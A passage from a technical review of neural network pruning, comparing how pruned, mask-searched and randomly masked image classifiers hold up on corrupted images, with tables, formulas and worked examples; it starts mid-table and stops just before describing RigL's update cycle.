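| ResNet-56 | 94.6% | 82.3% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-110 | 96.3% | 77.9% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 0% |
| DenseNet-22 | 79.8% | 76.0% | 24.9% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 81.6% | 76.8% | 0% |
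| DeeplabV3 (Pascal VOC) | 58.9% | 11.6% | 0% |

A prune potential of zero means only that every pruned version lost more than half a point on that corruption, and the loss could be 0.6 points or 16. On ResNet-20, the potential was zero or nearly zero for Gaussian, impulse and shot noise. If it were zero on these three of the 15 corruptions and unchanged on the other twelve, the average would fall from 84.9% to 67.9%, close to the 66.7% in the table. So most of the drop in ResNet-20's average could come from noise, the same weakness that Hooker found in gradually pruned networks.

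The excess drop for ResNet-20 reached a little over two points with weight pruning and three with filter pruning. It grew with sparsity in most networks, but showed little such trend in ResNet-101 or in WRN16-8, a wide residual network with few layers. VGG-16 and WRN16-8 could both lose 98% of their weights without harm on clean images, but their averages under corruption differed by 15 points, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to how many weights a network can lose under shift. Liebenwein and colleagues suggest that wide layers absorb noise better and that a shallow network amplifies it less.

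On noisy images, pruned networks gave the same answer as their dense parent more often than a separately trained dense network did. They could also usually classify an image from the 10% of pixels that most influenced the parent's output. Retraining seems to preserve most of the dense network's behavior but lose some of its tolerance for noise.

When training and retraining included eight of the corruptions, the gap nearly closed. ResNet-20's average prune potential was 84.7% on corruptions left out of training, compared with 87.5% on those included, and VGG-16's was 97.0% on both. But the held-out corruptions came from the same four groups as those used in training (the network was trained on shot noise and tested on Gaussian noise, for example), so this result provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of shift. The advice not to prune where shifts are unpredictable is sensible, though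 stricter than the WRN16-8 results require.

### Which retraining scheme Liebenwein used

*Lost in Pruning* uses learning-rate rewinding all the way back to the start of training. According to its algorithm and training settings, the remaining weights keep their trained values after each pruning step, and the network repeats the entire original training schedule. One caption calls this "iterative fine-tuning", which suggests a small, constant learning rate, but Liebenwein and colleagues cite Renda's work as their model.

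Diffenderfer and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that Liebenwein used a "lottery ticket-style" method. They attribute Liebenwein's poor results to network size, since pruning did more harm in smaller networks. This is a different explanation from the pruning method being unsuitable, and it needs its own evidence.

### Six methods on the same corruptions

Diffenderfer and colleagues test their hypothesis that a suitable compression method, applied to a sufficiently overparameterized network, gives a compact network at least comparable to the dense one in both clean accuracy and robustness. The words "suitable" and "sufficiently" make this hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on the method or the size of the network. The hypothesis does predict that some combinations of method and network will work.

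They trained five VGG-style and ResNet-style networks on CIFAR-10 with six methods, at sparsities of 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%. Five runs of each combination produced 750 pruned networks. One-shot pruning with fine-tuning and gradual pruning reduced accuracy on corrupted images, particularly at high sparsity. Iterative pruning with either form of rewinding improved it moderately. Edge-popup and biprop, which search for a mask over untrained weights, improved it the most, sometimes with clean accuracy slightly below the dense network's. A Fourier analysis, which disturbs images one frequency at a time, gave a broadly similar ranking.

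The supplement has exact figures for ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. The dense network, trained without augmentation, reached 95.1% accuracy on clean images and 73.7% on corrupted ones. The table's last column is the change in corruption accuracy minus the change in clean accuracy, so a negative number means an excess drop.

| Method | 80% sparse: clean, corrupted | 90% sparse: clean, corrupted | 95% sparse: clean, corrupted | Excess change at 95%, points |
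|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, fine-tuning | 94.6%, 73.6% | 94.1%, 71.5% | 93.4%, 68.0% | −4.0 |
| Gradual | 94.3%, 73.0% | 94.0%, 72.9% | 93.9%, 73.0% | +0.5 |
| Iterative, weight rewinding | 94.9%, 74.4% | 95.2%, 74.5% | 95.2%, 75.1% | +1.3 |
| Iterative, learning-rate rewinding | 95.6%, 76.3% | 95.6%, 76.6% | 95.7%, 75.8% | +1.5 |
| Edge-popup, global | 93.7%, 76.7% | 93.9%, 75.6% | 94.0%, 73.1% | +0.5 |
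| Biprop, global | 93.7%, 76.1% | 94.1%, 75.1% | 93.8%, 73.8% | +1.4 |

Another table in the supplement reports averages for the rewinding methods that differ from these by up to 0.8 points, so gaps of that size are weak evidence of a real difference.

On this network, the contrast between "traditional" and "lottery ticket-style" pruning is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. One-shot pruning didn't reduce accuracy on corrupted images at 80% sparsity, but reduced it a lot at 95%. Gradual pruning lost less than a point on corrupted images at every sparsity shown and slightly more on clean ones, so it had no excess drop. The supplement doesn't break down the results for these two methods by corruption, so the average could hide a loss on noise. Edge-popup gained three points at 80% sparsity but had a small loss at 95%. Only the rewinding methods beat the dense network on corrupted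 images by more than a trivial amount at all three sparsities.

### Rewinding or repetition?

Iterative pruning with rewinding differs from one-shot pruning in several ways. Diffenderfer and colleagues separated some of them by converting one method into the other in stages, using ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity. Standard one-shot pruning, which fine-tunes for 40 epochs after pruning, gave 68.0% corruption accuracy (see the table above). Extending fine-tuning to 148 epochs raised this to 70.9%. Rewinding the learning rate for those 148 epochs raised it to 72.6%, still below the dense network's 73.7%. Spreading the pruning over four or more rounds brought it to at least 75%.

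Repeated pruning therefore mattered more than rewinding in a single round. The improvement with weight rewinding also depended on multiple rounds. The usual small steps seem unnecessary, because four rounds to 95% sparsity remove about 53% of the remaining weights each time, while the standard procedure removes 20% in each of 13 rounds.

But more rounds also mean more training. If a full training lasts $T$ epochs and each of $n$ rounds rewinds to epoch $r$, the total is

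$$(n+1)T - nr.$$

With $T = 160$ and $r = 12$, one round takes 308 epochs, four take 752 and 13 take 2,084, compared with 160 for the dense reference. The staged experiment shows that one long round of retraining is not enough, but the later gains could come from either removing weights gradually or repeating the learning-rate schedule. Separating these effects would require training a dense network through the same cycles without pruning it.

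### Learning a mask without learning weights

Edge-popup removes a different ambiguity. In ordinary pruning, the training data influence both the mask and the values of the surviving weights, and it's hard to say which of the two is responsible for a change in robustness. In edge-popup the weights stay at their random initial values, so everything the network learns from the labelled images goes into the choice of connections. The procedure works like this:

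1. Draw random weights and give every weight $w_j$ a score $s_j$. The weights are now final.
2. For each batch of training images, switch on the weights with the highest scores, as many as the target sparsity allows, and run the images through that subnetwork.
3. Compute the loss and estimate, for every weight, whether turning it up from zero toward its fixed value would raise or lower the loss. This includes the weights that are currently off.
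4. Raise the scores of weights that would lower the loss, reduce the scores of those that would raise it, and start again with the next batch.

If $v_j = m_j w_j$ is the weight as the subnetwork uses it and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the basic update is

$$s_j \leftarrow s_j - \eta \, w_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}.$$

A mask entry can only be 0 or 1, so a tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, and the true gradient is zero. Edge-popup avoids this problem by treating the mask entry as if it changed with the score. The product in the update is closely related to SNIP's score, but edge-popup keeps the product's sign and updates the scores throughout training, which lasted 250 epochs in these experiments.

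Suppose four fixed weights, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, have scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At 50% sparsity, the network uses only the first two, which have the highest scores. If batch after batch indicates that using the third weight would reduce the loss, its score eventually passes 0.6 and it replaces the second. This changes what the network computes, although all four weights keep their original values.

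Biprop works in a similar way. *Understanding Robustness Lottery* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as optimizing "surrogate scores" that represent each weight's importance. Diffenderfer and colleagues started edge-popup from weights of equal size and random sign, so its networks were two-valued, like biprop's. This reduces the memory a ResNet-18 needs from 358 megabits to 2.23 at 80% sparsity. Edge-popup with ordinary random weights also beat the dense network on corrupted images at some sparsities, though by smaller margins, so the restriction to two values doesn't fully explain the robustness.

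There is a mathematical argument that such subnetworks exist. For a dense network of depth $\ell$ and width $w$ with bounded weights, a random two-valued network of depth $2\ell$ and width

$$O\!\left(\frac{\ell w^{3/2}}{\varepsilon} + \ell w \log\frac{\ell w}{\delta}\right)$$

contains, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a subnetwork that approximates the dense one to within $\varepsilon$. (This $\delta$ is a probability of failure, unrelated to Liebenwein's margin.) The theorem requires a random network much larger than the dense one, whereas the experiments searched within the same architecture. It also shows only that a subnetwork can imitate a robust dense network, so it can't explain why a pruned one would do better.

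### Which corruptions improved

The average over 15 corruptions hides a large difference between the methods. The next table gives each method's change in accuracy at 80% sparsity relative to the dense ResNet-18, in percentage points, calculated from the supplement's accuracies for each corruption.

| Corruptions | Learning-rate rewinding | Weight rewinding | Edge-popup | Biprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
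| Noise (3) | +1.8 | −0.8 | +13.6 | +11.5 |
| Blur (4) | +3.9 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Weather (4) | +1.6 | +0.7 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Digital (4) | +2.3 | +1.4 | +1.5 | +0.4 |

Nearly all of the gain from edge-popup and biprop was on noise corruptions. On weather corruptions, they did slightly worse than the dense network. Learning-rate rewinding brought smaller gains, but it improved results in every corruption group, most of all for blur. The two kinds of "lottery ticket-style" pruning evidently have different effects, though a single robustness score makes them look alike. Edge-popup's advantage on noise shrank from 13.6 points at 80% sparsity to 2.5 at 95%, which accounts for most of the decline in its average.

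### Augmentation and network size

Diffenderfer and colleagues repeated the comparison with AugMix augmentation, which leaves out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, and with Gaussian noise added to half of the training images. For the dense ResNet-18, AugMix raised corruption accuracy from 73.7% to 89.2%, and noise training raised it to 85.6%. Noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 46.5% to 91.3% but lowered accuracy under altered contrast from 78.2% to 70.6%.

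The table shows how the pruned networks at 95% sparsity compared with a dense network trained on the same kind of data.

| Change in corruption accuracy, points | No augmentation | AugMix | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, fine-tuning | −5.7 | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Gradual | −0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Iterative, weight rewinding | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Iterative, learning-rate rewinding | +2.1 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
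| Edge-popup, global | −0.6 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Biprop, global | +0.1 | −1.7 | −1.2 |

Learning-rate rewinding kept an advantage under both augmentation methods. With AugMix it also gained 0.6 points on clean images, so only 0.3 points of its advantage were specific to corruption. With augmentation, edge-popup fell behind the dense network even at 80% sparsity, where it had led by three points without augmentation. Augmentation probably supplies the noise tolerance that edge-popup otherwise provides, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. All these differences are small compared with the 15 points that AugMix added to the dense network.

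Network size mattered most for the mask-search methods. The supplement compares ResNeXt-29, with about 4.8 million weights, and a double-width ResNet-18, with about 44.7 million. At 95% sparsity and without augmentation, two versions of edge-popup (one with uniform layerwise ratios, one global) reached 69.0% and 69.9% corruption accuracy on ResNeXt-29, below the dense network's 71.2%. On the wide ResNet-18 they reached 75.6% and 75.9%, above the dense network's 74.6%. Learning-rate rewinding gained 0.9 points on ResNeXt-29 and 2.5 on the wide ResNet-18. But the two networks also differ in design, and larger networks did not always gain more from learning-rate rewinding. The gain was 2.1 points on ResNet-18 and 1.3 on ResNet-50, which is about twice as large.

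For anyone who needs a small model, a small dense network may be the more useful comparison. With AugMix, a wide ResNet-18 pruned to 96% sparsity by learning-rate rewinding, which left about 1.8 million weights, scored 91.2% on corrupted images. The dense ResNeXt-29 scored 88.2% with more than twice as many weights. Starting from a large network worked better here, where individual weights were removed over many rounds, whereas starting from a small one worked better in Shen's results for filter pruning. As Diffenderfer and colleagues acknowledge, stored zeros save no memory or time unless the software or hardware can skip them.

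They also combined up to six pruned networks, half trained with AugMix and half with Gaussian noise. One version averages all the predictions. The other compares the frequency content of a batch of 100 test images with that of the two training sets and uses only the networks whose training set matches better. With this second version, six wide networks at 95% sparsity reached 92.75% accuracy on corrupted images. They were compared only with single dense networks, so the result shows what accuracy is possible within a fixed memory budget but doesn't add to the evidence that pruning itself helps.

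### Where the disagreement could come from

Both studies rewound the learning rate, so the choice of rewinding over fine-tuning can't explain the conflict. Size is part of a better explanation. Liebenwein's ResNet-20, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 are narrow networks with fewer than two million weights each. The ResNet-18 in Diffenderfer and colleagues' supplement has 11.2 million, about as many as Liebenwein's WRN16-8, which lost little. The two studies' results therefore roughly agree where their networks were similar in size and build. But VGG-16 is larger still and did badly in Liebenwein's tests, and prune potential fell more for ResNet-110 than for ResNet-56. In Cassano's ImageNet experiments, which also used learning-rate rewinding, the larger network of each type lost more at high sparsity. Width may matter more than the number of weights, as Liebenwein suspected, but neither Liebenwein's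 study nor Diffenderfer's varied width while holding the rest of the design constant.

The studies also use different measures. Under prune potential, a loss of 0.6 points counts as a failure, and small fluctuations can change the result abruptly. In Diffenderfer's figures for ResNet-18 with weight rewinding, the change under impulse noise was −2.2 points at 80% sparsity, −0.8 at 90% and −0.3 at 95%. By Liebenwein's standard, the network fails at 80% and 90% but passes at 95%. An average over all corruptions can hide losses like these. But the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. With learning-rate rewinding, the same ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity stayed within half a point of the dense network on all 15 corruptions, which most of Liebenwein's networks could not do at any sparsity.

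The dense networks used for comparison are another possible cause. Liebenwein and colleagues retrained each pruned network with its parent's settings, while Diffenderfer and colleagues tuned the settings for each method. Their small dense VGG-style networks trained for 100 epochs with the Adam optimizer and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), while the pruned versions used stochastic gradient descent, weight decay and at least 160 epochs. Some of the large gains for edge-popup and biprop on those networks might therefore come from the training recipe. For ResNet-18, the rewound networks were a slightly different variant from the dense one. The dense network used the better-performing variant, which should have worked against rewinding.

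A later and broader study suggests that neither result is general. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?*, tested tens of sparsification methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, measuring performance under distribution shift, uncertainty of predictions, interpretability, and the shape of the loss around the trained weights. At an appropriate sparsity, lottery tickets could match or beat the dense network in all four respects. Performance under certain shifts and the quality of uncertainty estimates were more sensitive to sparsity than other aspects. The appropriate sparsities ranged from 20% to 99.08%, or from one to 21 rounds of removing a fifth of the weights. Because this range is so wide, knowing that a good sparsity exists doesn't help much in choosing one before testing on shifted data. Like Diffenderfer, Chen and colleagues recommend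 a good sparse subnetwork of a large model over a small dense model with a similar number of weights.

Iterative pruning with learning-rate rewinding can thus avoid the loss on common corruptions, at least in some wide networks trained on small images. Diffenderfer's tests used only corruptions and artificial frequency disturbances, so they don't show whether the gain extends to re-collected photographs or new domains. Neither study trained the dense reference for as many cycles as the pruned networks, so longer training may account for part of the gain over it.

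## How reliable is a network trained with a fixed random mask?

The iteratively pruned networks that beat their dense references had also trained for far longer. A network with a fixed random mask trains only once, like the dense network, and its connections are chosen at random. If it is as reliable as the dense network, neither extra training nor careful selection of weights can be the reason. Liu and colleagues found that large randomly masked networks distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution images about as well as dense ones do. They did not test accuracy on corrupted images of known classes. The evidence on that comes from a smaller study with a different basis of comparison.

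### Drawing the mask

A random mask keeps each weight in layer $l$ with probability $p_l$, independently of the others, so it has only one parameter per layer. With $p_l = 0.75$, a layer of 36,864 weights keeps about 27,600, with a standard deviation of 83, so two draws keep different weights but nearly the same number of them.

Uniform ratios give every layer the same share. A variant called uniform+ leaves the first convolutional layer dense and keeps at least 20% of the last, fully connected one. Erdős-Rényi-Kernel (ERK) ratios, named after a standard model of random graphs, prune large layers harder:

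$$p_l = \varepsilon \times \frac{c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} + a + b}{c_{\text{in}} \times c_{\text{out}} \times a \times b}.$$

Here $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are the layer's numbers of input and output channels, and $a$ and $b$ are the width and height of its filters. The constant $\varepsilon$ is the same for all layers and sets the overall sparsity. The denominator is the number of weights in the layer, so the number kept is $\varepsilon$ times the sum in the numerator. Doubling both channel counts quadruples the number of weights in a layer but only about doubles the number kept.

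Take two layers with 3×3 filters, one from 64 to 64 channels and one from 512 to 512, at 90% overall sparsity.

1. The small layer has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights and the large one 512 × 512 × 9 = 2,359,296. Together they may keep a tenth, or 239,616.
2. The sums in the numerators are 64 + 64 + 3 + 3 = 134 and 512 + 512 + 3 + 3 = 1,030, which add up to 1,164.
3. So $\varepsilon$ = 239,616 / 1,164, or about 205.9.
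4. The small layer keeps 205.9 × 134 ≈ 27,585 weights, which is 74.8% of them. The large layer keeps about 212,031, or 9.0%.

At 80% overall sparsity, the formula would give the small layer 150% of its weights, so that layer stays dense and the large layer keeps 18.75% of its own.

Liu and colleagues print the rule slightly differently, making a layer's sparsity proportional to one minus the fraction. Taken literally, that would put the two layers at 89.7% and 90.0% sparsity, which is almost uniform. The version above makes the share kept proportional to the fraction, as Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz (2023) do in *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse*. They add the filter's area (9) where the formula above adds its width and height (6), which raises the small layer's share only to 76.1%. They also propose "pyramidal" ratios, in which the share shrinks by a constant factor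 from each layer to the next, so that $p_l = (p_1)^l$.

| Ratios at 90% overall sparsity | Small layer keeps | Large layer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Pyramidal | 31.1% | 9.7% |
| ERK | 74.8% | 9.0% |

The large layer holds 98% of the weights, so its pruning ratio hardly changes. The choice of ratios mostly determines how much pruning damages the small layers, and pruning them less adds few weights to the network.

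The ratios can also come from a pruning method such as SNIP. One runs SNIP on the untrained network, counts the weights it keeps in each layer, and then redraws their positions at random. GraSP can supply ratios in the same way. The positions are random, but the ratios depend partly on the training data, since both methods use some of it.

### Accuracy rises with depth and width

Liu and colleagues trained ResNets of 20, 32, 44, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at sparsities from 10% to 90%, and averaged three runs of each. They also varied the number of filters in ResNet-20's first layer from 8 to 56 (the standard is 16), and added VGG networks of 11, 13 and 16 layers. They trained all networks, dense and sparse, for 160 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule.

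On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 could hardly match their dense references even at 10% or 20% sparsity, but ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 matched theirs at 60% to 70%. Widening ResNet-20 had much the same effect as deepening it, and in the largest networks even uniform ratios did about as well as ERK. One reason is that a large network still has many weights after pruning. ResNet-110 has about 1.7 million, so at 70% sparsity it keeps roughly half a million, nearly twice as many as a dense ResNet-20.

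The ImageNet experiments used ResNets of 18 to 101 layers and Wide ResNet-50 at 30%, 50% and 70% sparsity, with a few more sparsities for Wide ResNet-50. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 never matched the accuracy of their dense versions, but ResNet-101 and Wide ResNet-50 did at 30 to 50% sparsity. The table gives the accuracies that the paper states exactly.

| Network | Sparsity | Dense | ERK | SNIP ratios |
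|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 92.37% | 91.57% | 91.86% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 93.14% | 93.21% | 93.27% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 93.34% | 93.46% | 93.27% |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% | 78.11% | 76.28% | 77.55% |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70% | 78.11% | 74.50% | 76.81% |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 85% | 78.11% | 68.93% | 73.48% |

According to the paper's abstract, a randomly pruned Wide ResNet-50 outperforms the dense one on ImageNet. At 60% sparsity, the pruned network was half a point behind the dense one, so only the networks at 30% and 50% could support this claim. The sparse ImageNet networks also trained for 10 more epochs than the dense ones (100 versus 90), which could explain a small lead.

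Layer-wise sparsity ratios mattered little on CIFAR-10 but a great deal on ImageNet, where the advantage of SNIP's ratios over ERK grew from 1.3 points at 60% sparsity to 4.6 at 85%. Part of ERK's disadvantage comes from the last layer, which ERK prunes heavily because a thousand classes make it large. When Liu and colleagues gave the last layer a larger share of the weights while keeping overall sparsity at 70%, accuracy rose steadily, but by less than a point in total. Even ERK+, their version with a dense last layer, trailed SNIP's ratios.

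One possible explanation for SNIP's advantage is gradient size. Wide ResNet-50 networks with SNIP's ratios started training with larger gradients than those with ERK and ended up more accurate. But the dense network started with smaller gradients than the SNIP version and was more accurate than both. Differences in gradient size after the initial drop tracked the final differences in accuracy better. This correlation covers only a handful of networks and doesn't show that larger gradients cause higher accuracy.

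A randomly masked network can also outperform a smaller dense network but require more computation. Wide ResNet-50 with SNIP's ratios scored about two points higher than a dense ResNet-50 with the same number of weights, but needed twice the arithmetic. A weight in a convolutional layer is used in one multiplication for each position of the filter on the image, so weights in early layers, where the image is still large, require more arithmetic than weights in later layers.

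### Foreign images and calibration

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is the harder of the two foreign sets because its images look much like the familiar ones. The AUROC values for it lie roughly between 0.82 and 0.87. Large networks with random masks matched the dense reference with only 20% of the weights, and the ERK and SNIP ratios did better than uniform ones. Liu and colleagues report qualitatively similar results for the house numbers of SVHN, where most values are higher. At 80% sparsity, a large network can therefore detect foreign images as well as its dense reference even though it is less accurate, since accuracy matched the reference only up to 60 to 70% sparsity.

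The paper lists noisy CIFAR-10 images as a third foreign set but gives no results for them. Counting them as foreign would have made the distinction between foreign images and corrupted images of known classes less clear.

On CIFAR-10, expected calibration error grew with network size, for dense and randomly pruned networks alike. Pruned ResNet-20 networks were less accurate than the dense network, but their calibration error was as low or lower at every sparsity. Pruned networks matched the calibration of their dense references at sparsities as high as 80%, except for ResNet-110, the largest, which kept its accuracy well under random pruning but not its calibration. The errors were all small, between about 2 and 4.5 points, and they come from ordinary test images, so they don't show whether the networks stay well calibrated under distribution shift.

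On ImageNet, calibration and detection of foreign images closely followed accuracy. Small masked networks fell short of their dense references on all three measures, but the gap closed as networks grew. The foreign images came from ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar objects selected because a classifier was confident about them. AUROC ranged from about 0.20 to 0.55. Guessing gives 0.5, so most of the networks, including the dense ones, were more confident about the foreign images than about the familiar ones. A masked network that matches its dense reference on this test is therefore also poor at detecting foreign images.

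The large CIFAR-10 networks also resisted adversarial attacks better at mild sparsity. Liu and colleagues suggest that random pruning acts as a form of regularization that takes little compute and keeps a large network from fitting its training data too closely. This might also help with out-of-distribution images, but they did not test that separately.

### What a learned mask adds

Masks chosen at initialization lost no accuracy when Frankle and colleagues shuffled them, so choosing specific positions did not improve accuracy in those tests. A shuffled SNIP mask is a random mask with SNIP's ratios, so comparing SNIP with random masks that use other ratios shows how much the ratios matter. On Tiny ImageNet (small images in 200 classes), SNIP kept a ResNet-18 at dense accuracy up to 89.3% sparsity, while random masks with roughly uniform ratios did so only up to 20%.

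Many different non-uniform ratios seem to work, however. On ResNet-20, SynFlow removed less than 30% of the weights in the early layers and GraSP more than 60%, yet the accuracies of all the early pruning methods were within a percentage point of each other. GraSP's accuracy didn't change even when Frankle and colleagues removed the weights it rated most important instead of the least important. Shuffling sometimes improved the accuracy of SynFlow, which tends to remove whole channels. SynFlow removed 52% of the channels in VGG-16, but after shuffling almost no channels were fully removed.

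Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, independently ran similar tests on VGG-19 and a double-width ResNet-32. They used data with random labels and scrambled pixels to choose masks with SNIP, GraSP and one-shot lottery ticket pruning, then trained the resulting networks on the real data. Accuracy did not fall in this test or when they rearranged the masks within each layer.

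The lottery ticket result is the surprising one, because the ticket's mask comes from a fully trained network and, by the usual account, should contain information about which connections matter. The test suggests that this information is of little use once the weights are reset to their initial values. The next table compares these tickets with random masks and with learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the trained values. For the random masks, Su and colleagues used their own simple rule, under which deeper layers keep a smaller share of their connections.

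| CIFAR-10 accuracy | VGG-19, 90% sparse | VGG-19, 95% | ResNet-32, 90% | ResNet-32, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 93.77% | 93.42% | 92.97% | 91.60% |
| Learned mask, weights reset to initial values | 93.66% | 93.39% | 92.61% | 91.37% |
| Learned mask, trained weights kept | 94.14% | 93.99% | 94.14% | 93.02% |
| Learned mask, trained weights shuffled among the kept positions | 93.54% | 93.33% | 92.38% | 91.29% |

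Dense accuracy was 93.70% for VGG-19 and 94.62% for ResNet-32. On ResNet-32, keeping the trained weights gave accuracy 1.2 to 1.4 points higher than using a random mask. Moving the same values to other surviving positions removed the whole advantage, so it depends on which values are in which positions.

This last test doesn't change the mask, so it can't show how much the positions matter without the values. Frankle and colleagues tested this more directly on networks pruned by magnitude at the end of training. Shuffling the mask lowered ResNet-20's matching limit from 73.8% to 49% sparsity, and so did keeping the mask but redrawing the weights. On this network, learned positions without their weights were no better than random positions. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the learned positions had an advantage with fresh weights, but only at higher sparsities.

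*Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) offers a partial explanation for the early methods. Shuffling the mask or redrawing the weights barely changed the statistical distribution of the surviving weights in each layer. Before training, these changes can disturb little else, because no weight yet has a role that depends on its neighbours.

Those methods produce masks that are insensitive to shuffling, but other early masks can be sensitive to it. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a newer method that searches for a mask at or soon after initialization. Its ResNet-20 masks lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 when shuffled within layers, especially at high sparsity, although its layerwise ratios resembled those of other methods. Apparently, good positions for the remaining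 weights exist that early, and SNIP and GraSP fail to find them.

None of these tests used shifted images, but they bear on the gains from iterative pruning because learning-rate rewinding had the broadest gains under corruption in Diffenderfer's experiments. That method keeps trained weights, and a random mask drawn before training has none to keep. Learned masks can also fail at high sparsity. At 98% sparsity, learning-rate rewinding left VGG-19 at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, because ranking all the weights in one list can remove every weight in a layer. A random mask with preset layer ratios scored 92.45%, and choosing weights by magnitude within the same ratios did best, at 93.52%.

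### Corrupted images at a fixed number of weights

Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, tested random masks on corrupted images. They argue that ordinary pruning both makes a network sparser and leaves it with fewer weights. To separate these effects, they enlarged the network as they made it sparser, keeping the number of weights constant.

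The method comes from *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020), which found that ordinary accuracy improves with width at a fixed number of weights, up to a point. Accuracy improved even in purely linear networks, where extra width doesn't allow more complicated functions, so greater capacity can't be the full explanation. Doubling the width of a convolutional network roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the mask has to keep about a quarter of them to restore the original total. Quadrupling the width requires about 94% sparsity.

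Timpl and colleagues started from a one-layer network with 128 hidden units and from versions of VGG-11 and ResNet-18 with a quarter of the usual width. They tested the networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. As the networks became wider and sparser, accuracy on corrupted images rose, then fell at extreme sparsity. The rise came earlier on easy tasks such as MNIST. In separate experiments, they added layers instead of width, and modest depths gave the best results.

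They also repeated Hooker's check on individual classes and found that accuracy on the worst class did not fall in the wider, sparser networks. They conclude that compressed networks lose robustness because they have fewer weights, and that sparsity itself is harmless.

This is a reasonable reading of their results, but they compare against a narrow dense network with the same number of weights, not against the dense reference. The comparison suggests that a fixed number of weights may work better when spread over a wide network. On their account, pruning a wide dense network may still make it worse, because pruning removes capacity.

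The results also do not establish a gain in robustness beyond the gain in accuracy. Clean and corrupted accuracy rose and fell together, and the paper does not report the difference between the two changes. Each data point is an average over three networks, each tested on 1,000 sampled images. At an accuracy around 70%, the choice of images alone adds a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points per network, so the modest improvements are hard to distinguish from chance.

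Timpl and colleagues attribute the fall at extreme sparsity to loose connections between layers. VGG networks had trouble converging once only about 10% of the weights remained. ResNets tolerated higher sparsity, which the researchers attribute to skip connections, which carry a signal directly past a layer. Complete disconnection seems unlikely at 90% sparsity, at least beyond the first layer. A 3×3 filter that reads 16 channels has 144 incoming weights, and the chance that a random mask removes all of them is $0.9^{144}$, less than one in a million. At 99% sparsity, the chance is 23%. The difficulty at 90% may therefore come more from weak signals during training than from broken paths.

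The same researchers removed the smallest weights from trained networks, and accuracy on corrupted images then fell at lower sparsities than with a random mask. But they didn't retrain these networks after pruning, whereas the randomly masked networks were trained with the mask in place, so the result doesn't show that random masks are more robust than ordinary magnitude pruning.

### What a random mask can represent

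There is a mathematical reason why width helps. Gadhikar and colleagues prove that a randomly masked network can approximate any given target network if it is wider by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\log(1/s)},$$

where $s$ is the sparsity. In the simplest case they treat, a target with one hidden layer, the masked network also needs one layer more than the target.

The idea of the proof is to keep spare copies. Suppose the target needs a connection from unit A to unit B. The mask may have removed it, so the wider network holds $q$ copies of A, any one of which will do. The mask removes all $q$ connections with probability $s^q$. To keep this below some small $\delta$ takes

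$$q \ge \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log(1/s)}$$

copies. For $\delta$ = 1%, that means 7 copies at 50% sparsity, 44 at 90% and 459 at 99%. A real target has many connections, all of which must survive, and this raises the number of copies further, but only logarithmically. Gadhikar and colleagues also show that the factor is unavoidable in general. At high sparsity it is close to $1/(1-s)$, which fits the observation that random masks do badly there.

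The factor is large enough for any target, so practical networks can often use a smaller one. ResNet-56 matched its dense reference at 60% sparsity without any widening, presumably because CIFAR-10 doesn't require everything the dense network could represent. Because of the spare copies, a random network also contains weights it doesn't need, so it can be pruned again. Edge-popup, for instance, performed about as well when it started its search from a random network at 80% sparsity as from a dense one.

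The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. This gap is serious for reliability under shift because, as with the theorem on random two-valued networks, a wide enough masked network can imitate a dense network that fails on snow and blur just as well as one that handles them. Ordinary training optimizes accuracy on clean images, so it does not directly favor the robust solution. Sufficient width therefore removes one possible cause of failure, a mask too sparse to represent a robust solution, but the network may still learn a fragile one. The required width becomes impractical at extreme sparsity, so Gadhikar and colleagues expect that networks may have to rewire their connections during training, though probably not at moderate sparsity.

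## Does it help if the mask can change during training?

A network with a fixed random mask keeps the same connections throughout training. Dynamic sparse training replaces some of them as the network learns, which helps considerably on clean images at high sparsity. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*, claim that at low sparsity it also makes networks more accurate on corrupted images than dense training does. Their dynamically trained networks were more accurate in almost every comparison, but usually by less than a point. The study did not include networks with fixed masks at the same sparsity, so its results can't show whether changing the mask caused the improvement.

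### One cycle of removal and regrowth

Take a layer with 36,864 possible connections at 80% sparsity, so that 7,373 are active. Every 100 training steps, RigL does the following:

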